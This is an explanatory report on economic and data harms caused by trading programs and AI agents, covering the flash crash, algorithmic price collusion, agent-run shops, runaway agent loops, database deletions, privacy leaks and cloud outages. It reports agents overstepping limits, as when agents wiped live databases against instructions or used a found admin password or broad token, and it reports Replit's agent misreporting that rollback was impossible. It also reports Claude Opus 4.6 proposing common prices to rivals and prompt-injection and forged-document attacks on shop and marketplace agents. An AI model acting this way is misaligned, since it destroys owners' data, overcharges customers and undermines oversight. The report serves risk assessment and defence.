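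Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade that day and the three days before. They found that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. These traders and the slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000. These findings fit the regulators' account but do not independently confirm it, because the regulators had relied partly on an early version of the study.

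In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and cancelling them before they trade. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini market, millisecond by millisecond, and concluded that his orders were highly unlikely to have caused the crash. He had placed them far from the current price, where orders had almost no effect on later prices. They found the regulators' explanation consistent with the data, though they stress that nobody can rerun the market to test it.

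Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* instead emphasises the links between markets. Arbitrage traders normally buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one, which lets a seller in one market reach buyers in another. This arbitrage broke down before the crash. Yueshen adds in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the stocks in which it failed first also crashed first.

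The evidence best supports the view that the selling program was an important cause of the crash in a market already short of buyers, and that it would probably have done much less damage on a calmer day. Whatever its exact share of the blame, its design was flawed because it had no rule to suspend selling after a sharp fall in price. Such a rule would have worked without predicting how other traders would respond. No seller could have made that prediction for the whole market, since about 250 firms traded the E-mini between 2 and 3 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*.

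The effect of the pause is also disputed. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some share trades arrived later and later as the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The pause may therefore have been necessary for the recovery but not enough on its own. A pause still has a sound purpose, since it interrupts a loop and gives slower participants time to act, but one afternoon is weak evidence that five seconds is long enough.

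#### What the crash cost

Share values fell by hundreds of billions of dollars and then recovered. Most of this was not realised harm, because investors who held their shares all afternoon lost nothing. The losses fell on those who sold near the bottom, including small investors with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a set level. The exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level, so a sale at half the 2:40 price stood.

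Waddell & Reed, the principal whose program may have done the most to start the fall, also suffered one of the largest known losses. Yueshen estimates that the firm received between $98.6 million and $229.8 million too little for its contracts, or about 2.4% to 5.6% of the $4.1 billion it set out to sell.

### Prices that stay too high

The book-pricing loop ended because a price of $23 million is absurd, but a price that is 5% too high can last for years. Pricing programs that collude can produce prices that are slightly too high even if no seller has made an agreement or broken an instruction.

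The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They had simple learning programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. Each program saw the prices from the previous round, chose a price and kept a score for each choice according to the profit that followed. It had no instructions to cooperate and no means of communicating. The researchers measured the outcome with a profit index:

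Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a single seller would. It was typically between 0.7 and 0.9 with two sellers, and fell to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, so more competitors reduced the overcharging but did not remove it.

The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The rival cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both gradually returned to the high price. This made undercutting unprofitable, which is how human cartels deter their members from doing it.

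Critics object that these simulations exaggerate the danger. The programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take about 97 years at one price change an hour, or about eight years at one every five minutes. The simulated market did not change in that time, but real markets have new products, changing costs and customers who leave. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, also argue that such high prices can arise without any scheme of punishment, because the programs stop exploring too early.

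Three replies weaken this objection. Sellers can train their programs in a simulation before using them, so customers need not wait for the learning to finish. Buyers also pay the same high price whether it comes from punishment or poor exploration, although the cause matters to anyone trying to correct it. The third and strongest reply is evidence from a real market.

That evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used abrupt changes in how stations set their prices to infer which ones had bought the software. Most of these changes came at about the time the software spread. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, so the researchers used the decisions of each brand's headquarters to separate the software's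 effect from those differences.

An earlier working paper by Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting the software raised margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs, by 9% at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but they rose by 28% when both did. These estimates come from the draft, not the version published in 2024, so they give only a rough idea of the size of the effect. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, say more cautiously that the software may have softened competition.

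The comparison between one adopter and two is the most informative part of the study. If the software only helped stations understand their customers, a single adopter should also have gained. The result suggests that the interaction between the programs mattered, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers saw the prices and not the programs that set them.

A 28% rise in margin is much smaller than a 28% rise in price. If a station earns 8 cents on each litre, its margin would rise by about 2.2 cents. A driver who buys 1,000 litres a year would pay an extra €22, which few drivers would complain about, and a station that sells 3 million litres would collect an extra €67,000.

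#### Pricing agents that run on language models

Language models weaken the objection about learning time, because they already have general knowledge of business and need no training on the market. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 agents set prices in a simulated market with few sellers. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions changed how high prices went, and the agents' written plans stated the aim of avoiding price wars.

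Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by having them run shops, described a later test involving open agreement on prices in *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Several models ran competing vending machines in a simulation, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its rivals to propose common prices. It noted its success when they raised theirs. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its final bank balance, so the test shows what a capable model may do under such a one-sided instruction, but not how often a normal shop's agent would do the same. No comparable case with real customers is known.

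An owner who wants to avoid overcharging can cap the agent's margin and forbid it to contact competitors about prices. The ban on contact would have stopped Opus 4.6, but not the agents that Fish and colleagues tested, because those agents never communicated. Testing the agent with copies of itself would reveal some overcharging that happens without communication, but the owner may have no reason to run such a test.

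### Shops and marketplaces run by agents

The best-documented experiments with real money are small. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices, contacted suppliers and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The agent started with $1,000 and ended with less than $800.

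In Anthropic's Project Vend, an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's office. Its largest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It also let employees, who were nearly all of its customers, talk it into discounts. It turned down an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. The metal cubes cost the owner money directly, and the invented account could have cost customers theirs. The refused sale would not appear in any ledger, because the agent only failed to earn a profit.

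Anthropic's second phase, reported in December 2025, used newer models and added more agents, including a "chief executive" meant to keep the shopkeeper disciplined. Discounts became much rarer and the business mostly stopped losing money. But Anthropic gave little credit to the chief executive, which approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting a customer, helped more. This is consistent with the evidence on correlated errors.

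*We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars* (2025) describes a similar shop in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, which journalists tried to make fail. They persuaded the agent to give stock away. When a supervising agent intervened, they exploited the same weakness in delegation, using forged board documents to strip the supervisor of its authority.

These losses are small because the budgets were small. They are a poor guide to how much a shop with a larger budget would lose, and the models from 2025 are no longer current. The losses do show that ordinary customers who want a bargain will find an agent's weak points without any technical skill.

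*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulated a larger market in which 100 customer agents looked for services such as restaurant meals and home repairs from 300 business agents. Customer agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did. The customer agents also often made worse choices when search results were longer.

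The researchers also had some businesses cheat, by methods ranging from invented awards to instructions hidden in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted these attempts, but with GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the hidden instructions diverted all payments to the cheating businesses. The customers were simulated, so no one lost real money. If a company had used one of the vulnerable models for real purchases, only its spending limit would have capped its losses.

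The weaker side can also be harmed when no one cheats. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents made 186 deals worth over $4,000 in total. Employees with a more capable model got better prices on average, by a few dollars per item, but those with the weaker model did not notice that they were worse off.

A buyer can limit such losses with a maximum price for each purchase, a minimum number of offers to compare, and human approval for purchases above a certain amount. The maximum price must come from the principal or past invoices, because a price the seller's agent suggests as normal gives no protection. Comparing offers helps only if the agent judges them well, and the Microsoft result suggests that having more offers can make them harder to judge.

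### Agents that keep calling one another

An agent that runs on a language model costs money whenever it calls the model, because providers charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. Groups of agents cost more than single agents even when everything works. In *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), Anthropic reported that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its groups of agents about fifteen times as many. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 helper agents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist.

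A conversation between agents becomes more expensive as it grows, because each call usually includes the whole history. If every message adds m tokens, the total number of tokens read after n messages is:

m × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

If each message has 500 tokens and the model rereads the whole history for each new one, 100 messages require about 2.5 million tokens of reading and 1,000 messages about 250 million. At $3 per million tokens, that costs about $8 for 100 messages and $750 for 1,000, so ten times as many messages cost almost a hundred times as much. The cost grows more slowly once the history reaches the maximum length that the model can read. If that maximum is 200,000 tokens, each later call costs $0.60. Two agents that exchange a message every ten seconds would then spend about $216 an hour, or $5,200 a day.

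The most widely repeated report of such a loss is a blog post from late 2025, *We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production*. It describes four agents, two of which kept sending each other requests for 11 days before anyone noticed. The bill averages about $4,300 a day, which is plausible given the calculation above. But the post is one developer's account without independent confirmation. No public record shows how often such loops happen, and companies seldom have a reason to announce them.

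In this account the loss was about $3 a minute, compared with $10.2 million a minute at Knight. It reached $47,000 because nobody stopped it for 11 days. When losses build up slowly, an alert matters more than a way to shut the system down quickly, and a monthly invoice comes too infrequently to be a good alert.

A cap on the number of messages between two agents would have ended that loop, but it does not stop an agent that starts new helpers, because each new pair begins its own count. A cap on the total cost of the job covers both cases if it includes every helper. The program that runs the agents should enforce this cap, since an agent that has lost track of its task may also lose track of its budget.

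The cap should leave enough money to finish or undo a step in progress. If the budget runs out after an agent has ordered goods but before it has recorded the order, another agent may order them again. One way to avoid this is to give a warning at 80% of the cap, after which the agents may finish what they have begun but not start anything new.

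## Assessing loss, corruption and disclosure of data

Agents can destroy, corrupt or disclose data, and each harm needs its own estimate. People usually notice destroyed data quickly because something stops working, and a backup can restore it. Corrupted records look normal, so people and other agents may rely on them for months while the error is copied into the backups. Disclosure leaves the data intact but gives it to someone who should not have it, and the person the data is about may never find out.

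### Four deletions

Four recent data deletions have detailed public accounts. Each involved a single agent, so the accounts show how an agent comes to destroy data but not how interaction between agents contributes.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts what its agent builds. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without approval. According to Fortune (2025), the agent still ran commands that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data, but he later wrote, in a post quoted by LatestLY, that the rollback worked. Most of the detail comes from Lemkin, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and began separating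 development databases from live ones.

Masad's remedy implies that the shared database was to blame. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rebuilding the situation offline in two versions, one whose software tests shared the live database and one whose tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. The rebuild cannot show what happened inside Replit, but it does show that the shared database was dangerous even without an unusually careless model.

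In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev lost the live database of DataTalks.Club, his online course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. He described the accident, under the name alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. Grigorev managed his servers with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud resources and records what it has built in a state file. He had left that file on his old computer, so when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Terraform for a new website, Terraform began to build everything again.

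Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile copied his old files across. The agent unpacked them, which replaced the new state file with the old one. It then proposed cleaning up with a single Terraform command, and Grigorev let it run because the reasoning sounded right. The command removed everything listed in the old state file, including the live database and its automatic backup snapshots. Amazon, which hosted the database, found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion.

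The account comes only from Grigorev, but it is detailed and unflattering to him. He writes that the agent had advised him to keep the two projects apart, and that he refused, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Fortune (2026) identifies the root cause as a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also depended on the old list arriving while the agent was working. Reviewing the agent's plan at the start would not have revealed the danger.

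In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells booking software to car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it permitted every action on the company's account with Railway, its hosting provider. In nine seconds, one request deleted the live volume and the backups stored on it.

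Crane restored a three-month-old backup. His customers had renters arriving that Saturday and no record of who they were, so he spent the day helping the customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from copies it keeps elsewhere in case of disaster, two days after the deletion according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

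Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the token, the deletion and the recovery. Crane is the only source for the staging task and the customers' difficulties. The two accounts conflict on one point. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower tokens, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but Railway had not made the choice obvious.

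The fourth case reached the press in early October 2026. A developer had asked Claude Code for eleven repairs to software that analyses stock-options data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The last required a fresh test copy of the project, and the old copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but lead to another location, in this case the live files. The agent wrote a script to clear the old copy, and the script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live and the rest belonged to the old copy.

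The script had an incomplete safeguard against following links. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* explains that it recognised symbolic links, another kind of pointer, but not junctions. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* instead reports that it protected the junctions but missed the folders beneath them. The developer admitted that he had not been using a remote copy properly. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* notes that nobody has said exactly how many files were recovered.

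All of these reports go back to one Reddit post that no longer exists, so this is the weakest of the four cases. Caution is justified with incident records in general, since Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 they checked against fuller sources, usually changing a number, a date or a model name.

### A controlled study of database mistakes

Case reports cannot show whether a different model, stricter permissions or another database would have reduced the damage. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tried to separate the effects of these factors in two experiments.

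The first used no model. The researchers wrote scripts for 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, emptying it or changing every row, and ran them on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, four common database engines (the programs that store and retrieve the records). They then tried to recover the data with each engine's own tools. Without any preparation, the engines differed on only one of the 21 mistakes that applied to at least two of them. PostgreSQL and SQLite could undo a table deletion inside an unfinished transaction, but MySQL and MariaDB could not.

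With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, permanent losses of protected records fell to zero. PostgreSQL, for example, went from 17 damaging mistakes to none. This was an easy test, because nobody made legitimate entries between the backup and the mistake. In real use, restoring an SQLite backup, which is a plain copy of the file, would lose the entries made since that copy. The backups for the other three engines include a log of changes, which staff can replay up to the moment before the mistake.

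The second experiment put an agent in charge of an invented online shop with a live area and a staging area. Six small models that anyone can download took turns as the agent on nine engines, for a total of 9,468 trials. Each task, such as reducing disk usage or cleaning up staging for the testers, contained a hazard that the instructions did not mention. Every 50th live record counted as protected. The main measure was whether a trial permanently lost or wrongly altered any protected record, even after the researchers used whatever undo the engine offers by default.

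The table shows six of the engines, and each figure is based on 431 or 432 trials. "Restricted" means the agent could read and change records but in most cases could not delete or empty whole tables. The last two columns leave out trials in which the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table.

| Engine | Any protected record lost, default access | Same, restricted | Original records lost, default access | Same, restricted |
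|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 3.9% | 3.7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 0.2% | 11.1% | 0% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% |

Agents using Cassandra were no more careful than the others and destroyed protected records in 14% of trials. However, Cassandra takes a snapshot before deleting or emptying a table, and those snapshots reversed every loss under default access. ClickHouse keeps a deleted table for eight minutes, which reduced its losses from 16% to 4%. The researchers added this recovery step after seeing the first results. They ran it seconds after each mistake, so a deletion noticed an hour later would have been permanent on ClickHouse.

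Restricting permissions reduced losses only where it blocked the exact operation that caused them. On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, which the restricted agent could not use. On PostgreSQL, agents lost original records just as often with restricted access, because they could still delete rows. In 11 of the 21 PostgreSQL trials that lost original records under default access, the agent had obeyed an instruction, planted in a customer support note, to delete all cancelled orders. In the disk-space task, agents blocked from emptying or deleting a table worked around this by deleting rows from it in 6 of 36 comparable trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

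The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine. Under default access, the rate of permanent data loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models and from 0% to 15.5% across engines. So no single factor determines the damage, although snapshots and backups limited it most reliably.

These percentages are not forecasts for a real company. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and larger commercial agents may do better, though Wang and colleagues found that five current models from leading developers repeated reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs. Each engine also had only 12 main tasks in three wordings, so many of the 432 trials nearly repeat one another and the differences between engines are less certain than they look. Three of the seven hypotheses that Kaya and colleagues fixed in advance passed, two of them largely because of how the comparison was designed.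 They disclose a conflict of interest, since they make a database tool, and they published their records and code.

### What several agents add

Every trial in that study had one agent. Its results still help to estimate three dangers that grow with the number of agents.

Agents can share credentials without anyone having planned it. A token in a readable file raises the permissions of every agent that can open the file, as PocketOS discovered with one. Kaya and colleagues had planted an administrator's password in a table, and in 106 trials with restricted access the password appeared in what the agent read. The agent used it in 24 of them, or 23%, mostly after the database had refused a request. If five agents each see such a password, and each independently has a 23% chance of using it, the chance that at least one does so is:

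1 − 0.77⁵ ≈ 0.73

The real chance could be lower if the agents are copies of one model and tend to make the same decisions. It also depends heavily on the model, since one of the four main models used the password in 20 of 70 cases and two never used it. A shared credential also makes it harder to trace which agent acted, because the database's log shows the same name for every agent.

Agents that work on the same data in parallel can corrupt it even if each one does its own job correctly. Suppose a stock record shows 120 units. One agent reads it to add a delivery of 30 while another reads it to subtract a sale of 20. The first writes 150 and the second writes 100, so the record ends at whichever figure was written last instead of the correct 130. Databases can prevent this by rejecting a write if the record has changed since the agent read it, but shared files and spreadsheets often have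 no such check. The developer's eleven repairs ran one after another. If eleven agents had done them in parallel, the cleanup script would have deleted files that the other ten were still editing.

One agent may also be able to delete another agent's backup. In the database study, 392 trials with default access ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of them the agent had destroyed only the backup copy of the orders table. Most of those agents had been told to remove everything not on a list of tables in use, and the list left out the backup. The rest were trying to free disk space. In a group, an agent doing cleanup could delete the copy that another agent needs to undo a risky change, much as the two softbots each deleted one copy of a file because the other copy existed.

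### Corruption

A false record does more damage than a false message because it lasts longer and shows less of its history. When an agent writes "1,200 units" in a message, the recipient can at least see who sent it. When it writes 1,200 in a stock table, the next agent finds the figure where correct figures are kept, usually with nothing to show whether it came from a count, a guess or another agent's summary. If the purchasing agent then bases an order on it, and the accounts agent bases a budget on the order, there are three wrong records, and the last two seem to confirm the first. The AI Village agents' imaginary contact list spread in a similar way, although it existed only as a claim.

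An agent can corrupt data while trying to fix a problem. One task in the database study asked the agent to fix a nightly revenue report that kept failing. The cause was five orders with negative totals. In 19 of 612 trials (about 3%), the agent deleted live orders. Such a repair can get the report running again, but the report then leaves out part of the company's business. The study's main measure did not count these deletions because the rows were not protected, and the researchers found them only by reading transcripts. According to NDTV, Lemkin accused Replit's agent of a related fault, hiding bugs with fake data and fake reports. Replit confirmed its agent's deletion of data, but there is no comparable confirmation of the fake data on record.

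Backups preserve such errors because they copy whatever is in the database. If a company keeps 30 daily copies and notices the error after 45 days, all 30 contain it. If it notices after ten days, a clean copy still exists, but restoring it also removes ten days of correct entries. At 400 entries a day, the company would have to re-enter 4,000 records to correct an error that may have affected only one. Replit's rollback has the same drawback, since it reverts the code, the database and the record of the conversation with the agent together, according to a description quoted in The Stack.

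A company therefore needs to be able to correct individual records, which requires a history that records each change's old value, new value, the agent that made it and the source the agent used. Staff can then find and correct every record that depends on the false one without changing the rest. The store should write this history itself, because agents may not report the damage they cause. In the database study, the agent gave no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials that caused it, mostly because it ran out of turns before writing its report.

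Permissions also fail to prevent corruption, because the agents that can corrupt a record are usually the ones whose job is to write it. In the scripted part of the study, restricted access prevented every deletion of a whole table but none of the mistaken changes to every row. The better test is to compare the data with something the agents cannot write to, such as a bank statement or a physical count of the stock. The time between these comparisons determines how long an error can go undetected, and so how many days of backups the company needs to keep.

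### Disclosure

An agent that serves several people holds information that some of them should not see. Suppose an employee asks an office agent to move her meetings because of hospital appointments, and her manager later asks the same agent why the project is late. An honest and complete answer would mention the hospital. That answer would be wrong because she gave the information for a different purpose, even though both requests are legitimate and nobody has attacked the agent.

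Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested models on cases like this in *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*. In the hardest version, a model received the transcript of a meeting in which some participants discussed a secret about a colleague before that colleague joined, and had to write notes that the colleague would also read. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39% of cases and ChatGPT in 57%. Instructions to respect privacy did not solve the problem. Both models are now old, so the figures are a poor estimate for a current agent, but the test is still a good one to repeat and needs only a transcript, a secret and a list of readers.

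Groups of agents can leak data in the messages they send one another as well as in their final answers. *AgentLeak* (2026) examined both in invented cases from health care, finance, law and business. Groups leaked private data in their final answers in about 27% of runs, compared with 43% for single agents. But in about 69% of runs, the messages between agents contained data that the recipient did not need. Someone who checked only the final answers would therefore have judged the groups safer than single agents and missed most of the leaks.

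The severity of an internal leak depends on who can read the message. If one company runs all the agents and nobody opens the logs, the leak is a hazard but not yet a disclosure. If the receiving agent belongs to another company, the data has already left the first company. Even inside one company, each message may leave a copy in both agents' histories and in a log, so one medical detail about an employee that passes through four agents can end up in eight or more places. A later request to delete it has to reach all of them.

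Agents can also jointly disclose information that none of them discloses alone. For example, a calendar agent might tell colleagues that an employee is away every Tuesday morning, which they need to know, while an expenses agent shows the team's budget holder her taxi fare to a cancer clinic on a Tuesday. Someone who sees both could infer, rightly or wrongly, that she has cancer. Testing each agent separately would find nothing improper, so an assessor has to combine what one reader could obtain from all of them.

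There is less public evidence of actual harm from disclosure than from deletion. Victims of a deletion know about it and often write about it, whereas someone whose manager has read a sentence the manager shouldn't have seen usually doesn't know. The database study doesn't fill this gap, because the researchers planned to measure whether agents put protected records into their output but never built the measure. The small number of known cases is therefore not a sign that disclosure is rare.

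### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Destruction | Corruption | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Strong if they withhold the damaging operation | Weak for agents that must write | Strong, because an agent cannot reveal what it cannot read |
| Backups outside the agents' reach | Strong, up to the last copy or logged change | Useful only if a copy is older than the error | None |
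| Staged deletion | Strong during the waiting period | None for edited records | None |
| Human approval | Good for a few clearly described actions | Weak, because a wrong figure looks like a right one | Good for a few outgoing messages |

Filters that look for planted instructions would not have prevented any of the four deletions, because nobody attacked those agents. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents with real harm that they studied.

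*Permissions.* It is useful to assess what an agent could do with everything it can read, including forgotten tokens. PocketOS had told its agent not to take destructive steps, but a token in the agent's files allowed them. Searching those files for credentials takes little effort and would have found it. Grigorev's experience led him to a similar view, and Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, argues that access boundaries matter more than attempts to block every dangerous command. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that GPT-5.6 most commonly deleted files by accident when users had given it full access without a sandbox, which stops a program from writing outside a closed area.

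For disclosure, the same principle means filtering the data before it reaches the agent. A scheduling agent that receives only "unavailable, Tuesday 9 to 12" has no diagnosis to leak, even if it handles a question badly.

*Backups.* In three of the four deletions, the nearest copy was deleted along with the original. Terraform removed DataTalks.Club's snapshots, PocketOS's backups were on the deleted volume, and the script destroyed the developer's Git store, which kept the history of his files in the same project folder. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) concludes that a local Git store is not an independent backup. A copy is independent only if an agent cannot reach any credential that can delete it.

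DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both recovered their data from provider-held copies that they had not known about or could not see. They were lucky, and such copies may not help in the next accident. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery that PocketOS got. The reply was that the two scenarios were very different, because the provider's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform does not manage. An automatic job also restores the latest backup to a new database every night and runs a query on it, which tests whether the backup can be restored and read.

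*Staged deletion* is a safeguard that hides data at once but removes it only after a delay. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent sent its request through another route that deleted immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that route. The delay has to cover every route, because an agent uses whichever one works.

The delay before deletion becomes permanent also has to be longer than people take to notice the loss. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour delay would have ended on Sunday afternoon, before staff at many firms return to work. The agents must not be able to shorten the delay. An agent told to free disk space may permanently remove files staged for deletion because they still take up space.

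*Human approval.* In the replications by Wang and colleagues, the five models caused no harm when the user had to confirm the action. Those sessions show that a confirmation can stop the mistake, but not how well a busy person would respond to one. A reviewer who gets all their information from the agent will usually share its mistake. Grigorev, for example, read the agent's proposal to run the Terraform command and agreed because he too believed that only the duplicates were on the list.

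More agents make approval harder in another way, because their requests arrive together. If n agents each make r requests an hour and a proper review takes t hours, the work for reviewers is:

load = n × r × t

If ten agents each make 12 approval requests an hour and each request takes two minutes to review, they create 10 × 12 × (1/30) = 4 hours of review work every hour, so four people would have to review without a break. A single reviewer would have 30 seconds for each request and in practice will begin to approve without reading. Little will correct this habit, since if one request in 500 is harmful, someone who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time.

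The remedy is to ask reviewers for approval less often. If only one request in twenty is for an irreversible action, and the program that runs the agents allows the rest without review, the load falls to 0.2, or 12 minutes an hour. This works only if that program, not the agent, decides which actions are irreversible, because an agent can misjudge what it is doing. PocketOS's agent, by its own later account, assumed it was deleting test data. An organisation can also measure how carefully its reviewers read by mixing in a few requests that look harmful but would have no effect, and counting how many are approved.

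A reviewer has more reason to stop at a request that names the live database and gives its number of records and the date of the newest backup outside the agents' reach than at one that says only "Remove duplicates with Terraform". The program should take these facts from the system itself. The same information also helps the agent. When Wang and colleagues added a warning after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence, the rate of harm fell for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that did not mention the hazard, the rate stayed between 83% and 98%.

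## Assessing damage to computer systems and services

A company can keep all its data and still lose a day's work if the systems holding it stop running. Agents damage systems in three main ways: an agent gives a wrong administrative command, many agents together use up capacity that others need, or agents break into other people's systems. Hours lost and users affected measure the severity of an outage or overload, but an intrusion may not disrupt service at all. The damage is then mostly the work of finding out what the intruder reached and replacing every password and key it could have read.

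### An outage at Amazon Web Services

In December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, temporarily lost a tool for tracking their spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, was involved. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said the interruption lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

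Amazon disputed this in a public statement. It blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. According to Amazon, the interruption affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer had contacted it about the problem. The company called the interruption brief but gave no duration, and it did not describe what Kiro had done. The press account also claimed there was a second outage involving AI tools, which Amazon called "entirely false". Reuters carried both versions, and nobody has publicly resolved the disagreement.

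Neither side is neutral, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were anonymous, but the two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The outage required both a role that permitted deletion and Kiro's choice to delete instead of making a smaller repair. The distinction between these causes matters when people decide who is responsible, but preventing similar outages means addressing both. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which addresses excessive permissions whether a person or an agent uses them.

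The damage was modest because customers' own servers kept running and the agent disrupted a tool for viewing cloud spending, which many people check only occasionally. The same command against a login service would have caused an outage of similar length for far more people. An assessor can therefore estimate potential damage by listing what each agent has permission to delete, who depends on it, and how long it takes to rebuild. If an environment takes six hours to recreate, its users lose at least six hours of access, even if somebody notices the deletion immediately.

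Several agents on the same system can make such an outage longer. Suppose one agent deletes an environment to rebuild it, and a monitoring agent, whose job is to keep services running, restores the old version. The first agent then deletes it again. Both agents are doing their jobs, but the service stays down until somebody stops one of them.

### How retries and replies overload a service

Programs usually repeat a request that fails, which is sensible for one program but can overload a service when hundreds do it together. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a minute and agents send it 900. A fault cuts its capacity to 400 for ten minutes. Each minute, 500 more requests go unanswered, and the agents resend all the unanswered requests along with 900 new ones. When the fault ends, 5,000 requests are outstanding. The service has room for only 100 extra requests a minute, so it needs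 another 50 minutes to catch up, and the disruption lasts an hour in total.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. If an agent attempts a task four times, its tool sends each request four times, and the network software beneath the tool does the same, one task can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests. Random waiting times between attempts help spread the load, but a limit on total retries is more reliable. If retries cannot exceed 10% of new requests, the service in the example receives at most 990 requests a minute and works normally as soon as the fault ends. However, most of the requests that failed during the fault are lost unless somebody submits them again later.

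Agents can also overload a service by answering one another. The spread number R, used earlier for errors, can also describe this if it counts the new messages that each message prompts. Two agents that always answer each other have an R of 1, so the conversation continues indefinitely without growing. If three agents share a channel and each answers every message from the other two, R is 2 and the number of messages doubles each round. Starting from one message, the tenth round of replies contains 1,024 messages. If each agent answers only one message in five, R falls to 0.4 and a starting message leads, on average, to fewer than two messages, including itself.

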